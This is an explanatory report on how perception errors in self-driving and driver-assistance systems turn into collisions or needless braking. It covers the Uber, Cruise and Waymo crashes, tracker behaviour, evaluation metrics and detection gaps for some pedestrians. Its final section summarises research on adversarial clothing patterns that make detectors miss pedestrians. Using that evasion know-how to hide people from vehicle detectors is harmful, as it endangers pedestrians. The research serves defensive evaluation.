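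The woman survived with severe injuries, and Koopman cites reports of a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and found that the car had taken avoiding action each time. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the case in January 2025, partly because Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

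## How does a perception error become a collision?

A perception error leads to a collision if it involves something the car should have reacted to and lasts until the car has too little room to stop. Most errors don't meet both conditions. A detector may miss a parked car that was never in the way, or lose a pedestrian for a tenth of a second and then find her again.

### How much room a car needs

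A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car's reaction delay runs from the first sensor reading to the brakes taking hold. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume a delay of 0.3 seconds for an automated car. At 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 29 metres, so the car needs 35 metres to stop. A perception error lengthens the delay, and each extra tenth of a second adds 2 metres. Halving the speed would cut the braking distance from 29 metres to about 7, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

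Uber's car in Tempe first detected Elaine Herzberg about 110 metres away, roughly three times the distance it needed. By the time its software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres were left. At 43 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 26 metres, so the car was already 4 metres short. The speed at which it would still have hit her follows from the same formula:

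impact speed = √(speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left)

The table shows the result of braking in several ways from that moment. Except for the first row, the figures are this report's own estimates, based on the NTSB's recorded speeds.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Braking builds up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | About 35 mph |
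| Braking builds up at 20 m/s³, Uber's limit after the crash | About 23 mph |
| Full braking at once | About 17 mph |

The estimates assume a road with enough grip, no braking before the emergency, and a pedestrian who is in the same place whenever the car arrives. The last assumption makes the estimates somewhat pessimistic, because with full braking the car would have reached her about 0.4 seconds later, and she would have walked about another half metre towards safety.

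If full braking had begun 0.3 seconds earlier, the car would have stopped almost exactly at the point of impact. Such a short delay matters because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A car that needs 1 more metre to stop still hits at 8 mph.

Lower speed leaves only a little more room for a late reaction. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was travelling at 18.4 mph when the injured woman landed 6.6 metres in front of it. The same braking would have taken 4.8 metres, leaving about 0.2 seconds for any delay, less than half the software's actual delay.

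### How trackers cover for missed frames

A single missed frame rarely uses up any of this time, because the tracker fills the gap. If the detector misses a tracked pedestrian, the tracker estimates her position as if she had kept moving at her last known speed. Someone walking covers only about 0.7 metres in half a second, so the estimate is usually close. After enough misses in a row, the tracker deletes her, because otherwise its list would fill up with people who have gone round a corner and objects that never existed.

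Suppose the tracker deletes an object after N misses in a row, and the detector misses it in any one frame with probability p. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a given run of N frames contains only misses is

p × p × ... × p = p^N

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and a tracker drops her after five consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given five frames are all misses is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Over a five-second approach at ten frames a second, the chance of losing her at some point is about 1 in 2,400. If the tracker drops her only after ten consecutive misses, the chance for a given run falls to 1 in ten billion. By this calculation, even a mediocre detector looks nearly perfect when its tracker tolerates enough misses.

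### Why misses come in runs

The arithmetic fails because misses are not independent, since whatever caused the first miss is probably still there for the second. If the detector misses a woman in a black coat on a dark road, it may miss her again a tenth of a second later because the coat and the road are still dark. A printed pattern that confuses the detector can also cause repeated misses, because it moves with the shirt it is on.

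Suppose the 10% average covers two kinds of pedestrian. Nine in ten are easy to detect, and the detector misses them in only 2% of frames. The rest are hard to detect, and it misses them in 82% of frames. The chance of five misses in a row for a pedestrian picked at random is now 3.7%, which is 3,700 times higher than if every pedestrian had the same 10% miss rate. Almost all of the risk falls on the hard group, for whom the chance is 37%. Raising the tracker's limit to ten misses still leaves them a 14% chance of reaching it.

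Trackers often also have a rule for adding objects, which works against the same people. In the simulation study *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), the software passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four frames in a row. This keeps out brief false alarms, but for the hard-to-detect pedestrian in the example, the chance of four detections in a row is only about 1 in 1,000.

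Detectors sometimes miss the same object for many more frames in a row than they would if each miss were independent. Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of driving data. One of them, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, missed a car directly ahead in its own lane for 38 frames. Objects in nuScenes are labelled twice a second, so this lasted about 19 seconds. BEVFusion missed 40% of the cars in nuScenes. If those misses were independent, the chance of 38 in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. However, BEVFusion may have detected the car but misplaced it, because the researchers counted a miss whenever no reported box had its centre within 2 metres of the car's actual centre.

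A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first, and cameras and lidar both have trouble detecting a black coat at night.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, argue that designers of emergency braking also expect perception errors to be rare, short and mostly unrelated to one another. They simulated a car following another on a highway and deleted the leading car from the list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds. The cars collided in 27.3% of these runs and in none of the runs without the deletion. When the leading car reappeared, the controller treated it as new, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. At 65 mph, a car covers 17 metres in that time.

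We can infer little about real cars from these percentages, because the controllers were simple and the researchers chose the errors themselves. The mechanism is more convincing, since the software in Tempe also lost time by treating an object it had already detected as new.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to danger

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision is a single number that summarises the trade-off between the two across all confidence thresholds. In its basic form, it gives every object of a class the same weight. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

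Average precision also ignores the order of errors. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that detection metrics generally disregard how boxes relate from one frame to the next. A detector that misses a pedestrian in five scattered frames can therefore get the same score as one that misses her in five consecutive frames, although only the consecutive misses are likely to make the tracker lose her.

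Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to weigh errors by their effect on the car's plan instead. They first trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive, given a map and the objects around it over the previous two seconds. The network divides the area around the car into small squares and gives each a probability for every quarter of a second over the next four seconds. To score a detector, the researchers run the network twice, once with the real objects and once with the objects the detector reported. They then measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

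KL divergence = sum over all squares of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Here P is a square's probability given the real objects, and Q is its probability given the reported ones. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is the sum of the divergences over the four seconds. It is zero if the detector was perfect or if its errors did not change the plan.

In a simplified case, the network chooses between stopping and driving on. With a pedestrian ahead, it gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses her, the probability falls to 0.1 and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind, and the probability of stopping falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. Average precision could count the two misses equally.

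Philion and colleagues tested their measure, PKL, against human judgement. They picked 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score, a refinement of average precision, differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online workers gave 730 answers and agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. The result supports PKL, but the errors were artificial, and the researchers doubted that all the workers understood the task. The study also used people's sense of danger as a stand-in for crashes.

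Schreier and colleagues tested how closely such measures tracked simulated crashes, and the older ones did better. They put 16 detectors into the same driving system, drove each over 36 simulated routes, and calculated the correlation between each score and the number of collisions, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Average precision reached 0.90, and a version weighted towards nearby objects did best, at 0.955. The better of two measures based on changes in the planned path reached 0.77. The study did not test PKL, and it used only one planner. Its detectors came from eight designs, each at two stages of training, so some of them may have been better at everything.

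The two findings are compatible, because choosing between detectors is a different task from finding the dangerous errors of one detector. A detector that misses fewer objects overall will probably miss fewer in the car's path as well, so average precision can rank detectors fairly well. But an engineer can't use it to decide which of ten thousand misses to fix first. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) similarly found that PKL agreed with average precision overall but behaved differently at intersections, at high speed, at night and in rain.

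### What later measures add

Comparing only the final plans can miss a serious error that happens to leave the plan unchanged. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore looks at the scores the planner assigns to its options. In one of its examples, false objects close to the car greatly changed those scores but hardly changed the car's behaviour, and the error barely affected PKL.

Two measures from 2025 change what counts as an error. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* scores only objects that are in view and matter to the car's planned driving. It measures the distance to an object's nearest surface, which is the part the car would hit, instead of its centre. It treats overestimating that distance as especially dangerous. *EPSM* scores lane detection together with object detection. On a dataset of simulated accidents, it identified dangerous errors that conventional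 scores missed.

Kaul and colleagues do without a planner and return to the stopping-distance formula, which they rearrange to give the braking that an error calls for:

braking needed = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × delay))

For a false alarm, they multiply the average of this braking by how long the false object lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. For a miss, they also account for the other vehicle's acceleration and take the highest braking needed at any moment. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for danger.

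Most errors above the thresholds are still not emergencies. The researchers' test for a possible collision ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require hard braking were not in the test car's path. The researchers recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, not to certify that a system is safe.

Fixing perception errors does not always improve the driving. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 frames from nuScenes and fed both results to a simple braking controller. The higher resolution changed the controller's score on only 273 frames. Across several datasets and planners, between 34% and 62% of the score changes were for the worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but placed it in the car's path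 instead of beside the car. The controller braked hard, which was less safe than if the detector had missed the bus.

The high share of harmful changes may be partly due to the test setup. The researchers used a general-purpose detector without retraining it for driving, and estimated positions from a single camera. They also judged each frame separately, so the car had no chance to drive on and correct itself.

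A related paper, *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses the planner to choose which parts of a scene to examine closely. The software starts with a quick low-resolution scan, then inserts imaginary objects at different places and checks whether they would change the planned action. It looks again in high resolution only at the places where an object would change the action and at the detections that the current action depends on. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, an extra object ahead would not change the action, so the software rechecks only whatever made the car brake.

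On three driving datasets, this method produced the same action as a full high-resolution scan on about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The full scan is a better detector, but it still makes mistakes, and the method copies them.

### When the car brakes for nothing

The danger that needless braking poses to the vehicle behind depends on the gap between the two. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the speed the first car loses multiplied by the second driver's reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 13 metres if the first car slows by 20 mph, and by 44 metres if it brakes from 65 mph to a stop. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of only 29 metres, which is enough in the first case but not the second.

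This helps explain why a US investigation into what drivers call "phantom braking" ended without a recall. NHTSA began investigating nearly 695,000 Teslas in 2022 after hundreds of owners complained of sudden slowing. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) says owners described drops of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed while cruise control or another driver-assistance feature was on. Tesla updated the software, and Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. The agency judged the risk of rear-end collisions low. Complaints had risen after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, but they also rose after it announced a recall for phantom braking that year, so publicity may account for some of them.

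Automatic emergency braking can slow a car sharply. In 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because their front-camera software could trigger it without cause. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) lists 376 reports of false braking over about 18 months, including four in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. That is about one report for every 1,100 vehicles. The true rate is probably higher, since many drivers never report false braking.

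A heavy truck can brake needlessly when it misjudges the position of a real object, just as it can when it detects an object that isn't there. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026 because their radar software could revert to a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left. Slow or stationary objects in the left lane could then trigger the brakes, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* (2026). Paccar had eight reports of the problem and none of injuries. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks that involved 24 reports of crashes and one of a death, though a report does not establish that the braking was false or that it caused the crash.

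Opponents of mandatory emergency braking cite cases like these. Soon after the Paccar recall, NHTSA gave carmakers two more years to meet its emergency-braking rule for new passenger vehicles, which had been due to apply from 2029. The agency explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

A car can avoid some needless braking by waiting to see whether an object is still there. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, a false object triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Ignoring objects that brief would have prevented most of the needless braking, but it would also have delayed braking for every real hazard by 0.3 seconds. In Tempe, a car that braked just in time to stop before reaching Herzberg would have hit her at 17 mph if it had braked 0.3 seconds later.

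## Which pedestrians do driving systems still miss?

Automatic braking in ordinary cars works worst for pedestrians on dark roads, and reflective clothing can make it work even less well. Published pedestrian detectors also miss children more often than adults. Driverless cars carry more sensors, but they can still hit people who were hidden from view. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a girl who had been hidden behind a queue of cars. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to come into view.

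A car can hit someone without its detector missing anybody. If a van hides a person until she is five metres from the bumper, even a perfect detector will report her late, and driving more slowly beforehand is the main thing that could help. Better training data can reduce missed detections, but it cannot make a hidden person visible. The software may also detect a person but misjudge where she will go, as Uber's did in Tempe when it predicted that Elaine Herzberg would move up the left lane.

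With driver assistance, a person is still responsible for the car and, if careful, can stop for a pedestrian the software misses, but a robotaxi has no driver on board to do that. Robotaxis also usually have more sensors, so test results for driver assistance are a poor guide to how well they detect pedestrians.

### Dark roads and reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has found that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crash rates by 27%. The effect is negligible on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), but most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

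IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of how a pedestrian's clothes affect crash prevention systems. The institute's researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed in front of them. The dummy's outfits included a black sweatshirt and trousers, the same clothes with reflective strips added, and a reflective jacket over black trousers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Reflective Risks*. The researchers lit the crosswalk at the federally recommended level, at half that level or not at all.

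Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru avoided it in all but one run. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips.

Reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car, so drivers notice them from far away. In a camera image, the strips may appear as a few bright bars on a dark background, which looks little like the people in a detector's training images. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tests measured whether the cars braked, not what their software detected. Whatever the cause, it moves with the wearer, so a system that misses the person in one frame is likely to miss them in many frames in a row.

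The test used only three models and one dummy, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the Subaru's result shows that carmakers can avoid it. IIHS president David Harkey called it "untenable" that clothes people wear for safety might hide them from cars, which is a particular concern for road workers.

### Glare, fog and dust

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes under the driver's supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the system was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one of the crashes, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

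NHTSA was concerned with whether the software could recognise poor visibility and respond appropriately, which is a different ability from detecting pedestrians. A car that recognises that its cameras are dazzled can slow down or alert the driver before anyone is in front of it. Otherwise, it will proceed as if the road is empty because it detects nothing there. This ability is especially important for Tesla, whose cars have no lidar to fall back on. Four crashes among so many cars cannot show that the software handles glare worse than people do, since low sun blinds drivers too.

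Darkness also limits Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Tesla extended its hours there from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in autumn 2026. Asked why it couldn't run later, Elon Musk said the company was trying to avoid hitting "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". A pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark road is much larger than a kitten but has the same lack of contrast on camera.

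### Children and people with darker skin

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled pedestrians by age, gender and skin tone. Detection rates were about 20 percentage points higher for adults than for children, and about 7.5 points higher for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. The rates for men and women differed by about one point.

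The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The gap between children and adults remained at about 20 points, but the revised summary no longer lists an overall skin-tone gap among the main findings. The age result was based on 20,115 labels, compared with 3,513 for skin tone.

Part of the age gap probably comes from size. If a detector can recognise a person only once their image reaches a certain height, a child 1.2 metres tall has to be a third closer than an adult of 1.8 metres. A detector that finds the adult at 60 metres would find the child at 40. A car that needs 35 metres to stop from 45 mph would then have 5 metres to spare for the child, compared with 25 for the adult.

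The evidence on skin tone is less settled. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) had also found that detectors did better on pedestrians with lighter skin, and that neither time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. Both studies used research detectors and ordinary camera images, so they do not measure the error rates of any car on sale. Skin tone should matter less to a car with lidar, which records no colour. Measuring how a particular car performs requires the same comparison on that car's software, ideally with the distance at which it first detects each person.

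### Robotaxis and people close to the car

Crash reports are a poor way to find out which people robotaxis fail to detect, because they leave out cases where a car passes an undetected person a metre away. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times, and its car was stationary in 82 of them. The other party was a passenger vehicle in 149, a heavy truck in 11 and an emergency vehicle in two, which leaves at most 24 for pedestrians, cyclists and everything else.

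Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports an IIHS finding that Waymo has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but that figure combines crashes of all kinds. A pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 in a crash involving a Waymo and at least one other vehicle, though the Waymo did not appear to be at fault.

Some of the clearer failures involve people right beside a robotaxi. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* also reports Waymo's account that he opened the door while the car was going 35 mph and tried to leave before it had stopped. Staying still is usually safer after a collision, as the Cruise crash showed, but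 here it kept the car's weight on his foot. The right response depends on knowing where the person is, and a wheel resting on a foot is hard for outward-facing sensors to detect.

A month earlier in San Francisco, a Waymo pulled away and killed KitKat, a cat that had been under it for several seconds. A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax him out. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports critics' view that a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong. The robotaxi may well have detected the woman, but to act correctly it also had to infer from her behaviour that something was under the car.

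### The child in Santa Monica

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the Santa Monica crash. It draws on video from a school camera and from the robotaxi. The agency describes its findings as preliminary.

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo Jaguar I-Pace had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. Now empty, it turned left and drove north up 24th Street at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at the junction. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one on the kerb side, went round the front and ran across the road, through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

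The robotaxi braked but still hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then got up and walked to the far kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. This was close to what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise crash.

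Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If so, she became visible too late for a car at that speed to stop in time, and the software did not miss her. Nobody outside Waymo has published the time of the first detection.

Early descriptions made the scene sound more unusual than the NTSB's does. Waymo wrote that the girl came from behind a tall SUV, and NHTSA's first summary mentioned "double parked" vehicles, whereas the NTSB describes cars waiting in line at a stop sign. Police said she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Where she crossed may matter for legal responsibility, but children often climb out of queuing cars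 at school drop-off.

### Would an attentive driver have hit her harder?

Waymo claims, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The model appears to be NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which simulates a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it appears.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares the company's software with a model driver. The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which the software had to respond to someone else's unexpected move. The software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and the model driver avoided 10. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the model driver is always attentive, and the researchers acknowledge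 that no such driver exists.

NIEON does not test whether the car was going too fast before the conflict began. In each simulation, the model driver starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen. The paper separates "conflict avoidance", which includes keeping to speed limits and allowing for blocked views, from "collision avoidance", the emergency braking or steering afterwards, and NIEON measures only the second. In Santa Monica, it could be used to compare how quickly a person and the car would have braked from 17 mph, but not to judge whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph.

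Waymo's narrow claim is believable. If the car and the model driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that the model driver starts braking only about 0.3 seconds after the car. Many real drivers would start later than that.

But the result depends heavily on the starting speed. The squared speeds in the stopping-distance formula show how the drop from 17 to 6 mph compares with a full stop from 15 mph:

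17² − 6² = 253, while 15² = 225

The distance in which the robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph was therefore more than enough to stop a car travelling at 15 mph. On the same assumptions, Waymo's model driver, who reacts more slowly than the software, would have stopped in time from 10 mph. These are rough calculations from rounded speeds, and they assume the girl would have come into view at the same distance from the car. Still, they show that driving two miles an hour slower could have made more difference than reacting faster.

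Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, makes the same objection without the arithmetic. He argues for comparing the robotaxi with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before an emergency starts. He writes that a child appearing between vehicles at that hour is ordinary: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a careful driver might have taken another route.

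*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) presents a simulated driver that updates its beliefs about other road users as a situation develops. Waymo (2026), whose staff helped develop the model, says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. Using it to simulate the 24th Street encounter from the moment the car turned the corner would be a fairer test than the 14 mph figure, but the company's announcement reports no such run.

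### Was 17 mph too fast for the street?

The robotaxi was probably within the speed limit when it braked. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore likely speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB's account does not give the car's speed at the boundary, and a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently.

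Driving at 17 mph was not careful beside a line of cars that children were getting out of, though plenty of human drivers would have done worse. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo to KQED. He said its cars obey speed limits near schools, while many human drivers don't, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more.

A legal limit sets a maximum for the whole street, and here there were several reasons to drive more slowly. The car had stopped outside the school moments before, at drop-off time, and the queue blocked its view to the left. Travelling at 10 mph instead of 17 would have added about nine seconds over 100 metres. A robotaxi that slowed to 10 mph beside every row of parked cars would be a nuisance, but a child is as likely to step out in few other places as on a school street at 8:30 in the morning.

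The software may have already slowed the car because of the school. The car was well below the 25 mph limit, but it had also just turned a corner and may simply have been accelerating. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether Waymo's cars adapt near schools. He doesn't give the company credit for it because he thinks Waymo would have mentioned anything that made it look better.

### What investigators have established

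NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency planned to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, how the software treats speed limits around schools, and what the car did after the impact. In November 2026 it opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

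In its account of 3 March 2026, the NTSB established the girl's route, the queue and the speed limits, but did not name a probable cause or judge whether 17 mph was appropriate. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the cameras caught her getting out of the car or moving along it, the software had some warning, and its failure to slow down would look more like an error in predicting her movements than a result of her becoming visible too late.

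NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, and how they detect and classify "children and groups of children". In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space under both questions is blank.

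## Can someone make a car miss a pedestrian on purpose?

Researchers can print patterns that make a camera-based detector miss the person wearing them, and in simulation such patterns have caused a car to hit the wearer. A real car is harder to attack because it tracks objects over time and often has other sensors. When researchers tried to hide traffic signs from four production cars, most of their printed patterns had no effect. There appears to be no documented case of anyone using such an attack to make a car hit a pedestrian on a public road.

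### How an adversarial pattern works

An adversarial pattern hides a person by pushing the detector's confidence score for that person below the threshold. Engineers train a detector by adjusting it until it gives the right answer on many pictures. An attacker makes the pattern through a similar process, but keeps the detector fixed and adjusts the pattern until the detector misses the person.

A pattern that works in a single photo is of little use on a street, where the light, the camera angle and the wearer's pose keep changing. The designer therefore tries to lower the score across many views at once. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, state this goal as a formula that, simplified, reads:

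best pattern = the p that minimises the average of C(x with p) over many images x

Here x is a picture of a person, "x with p" is the same picture with the pattern p on the person's body, and C is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a person.

Even if the average detection score is low, the detector may still find the wearer fairly often. Suppose it reports a person when the score is above 0.5, and the pattern lowers the score to 0.1 in seven frames out of ten but leaves it at 0.9 in the other three. The average is 0.34, yet the detector reports the wearer in three frames. If those three are spread out, a tracker that deletes people after five misses in a row will keep tracking her the whole time.

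The designer does not need a copy of the car's own software, because a pattern computed against one detector often works against others. Yan and colleagues computed patterns against each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. In every pairing, average precision fell below 45%, on a scale where the detector's results without the pattern count as 100%.

### Patterns worn by pedestrians

Yan and colleagues got their strongest results by adding the pattern to existing photos digitally and testing it on the same detector they had used to compute it. On one set of pedestrian photos, this left average precision between 1% and 28%, depending on the detector. They also printed the pattern on a 24 cm square and had volunteers wear it in offices and corridors. They report high success rates, but measured them only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera.

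Those distances may suit a camera in a doorway, but a car at 25 mph covers 1.5 metres in 0.13 seconds, so it has to detect the person from much farther away. At 30 metres, the same patch would look as small as a 1.2 cm square does at 1.5 metres.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that average precision also overstates the danger these attacks pose to pedestrians. A pattern may cause the detector to split one person into several small boxes, or to draw a box around only her upper body. Average precision counts her as missed if no box matches her outline closely enough, even though the car would still detect something in front of it to stop for.

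Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no box the detector reports overlaps that person. They tested 11 detectors on nine sets of images. By this measure, their pattern succeeded in at most 52% of images on unfamiliar detectors and at most 54% on unfamiliar image sets. But the measure is lenient in one respect, because an image counts as a success if any one person in it disappears. Cao and colleagues also note that patterns computed on low-resolution photos work poorly on the sharper images used in driving research, where each pedestrian fills a smaller part of the picture.

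Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, covered a whole outfit with a pattern designed for surveillance cameras mounted high above the street. They computed the pattern to fool YOLO-v2, a 2017 detector. In computer-generated street scenes, YOLO-v2 missed 90% of people in the patterned outfit, compared with 13% to 17% of people in plain or randomly patterned ones. YOLO-v12, a 2025 detector, found 92% of people wearing the pattern. A pattern that fools one detector may not fool a newer one, but someone could compute a new pattern against the newer detector.

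The pattern's effect on tracking depended heavily on the tracker. ByteTrack links boxes from a detector, and its failure rate rose from 8% without the pattern to 89% with it. QDTrack also compares what people look like from frame to frame, and its failure rate rose from 15% to 29%. SiamRPN++ follows a person's appearance without using a detector, and its failure rate rose only from 5% to 6%.

The pattern was more effective in the dark. In simulated sunshine, the detector missed people 6% of the time without the pattern and 42% with it. On a simulated clear night, it missed them 31% of the time without the pattern and 79% with it. Pedestrians are already hardest to detect at night, so an attacker would not need to lower the detector's confidence score as much.

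### From a fooled detector to a collision

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian in many camera frames and still stop for her. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often attacks on a detector change what the car does. They began with stop signs, which this kind of research had studied more than pedestrians, and tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors.

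The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from distances between 45 and 4 metres, and recorded how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car and discarded its detections of the sign at the same rates. The rest of the driving system worked normally, with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and ordinary steering and speed control. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph for every combination.

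The car never ran a stop sign, although the most effective attack had an average success rate of 71% against its detector. The tracker was always following the sign before the car needed to brake. In one combination, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres from it.

The 71% figure was misleading anyway. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector never found even an unaltered sign. Those five ranges account for more than half of the attack's score.

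However, the simulation probably makes the car look somewhat safer than it would be, because it discarded detections at random in each frame, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. The result also depended on how hard the car could brake. In a further test at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused no violations under either of two common tracker settings when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When braking was limited to 3.4, the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with one setting and 50% with the other.

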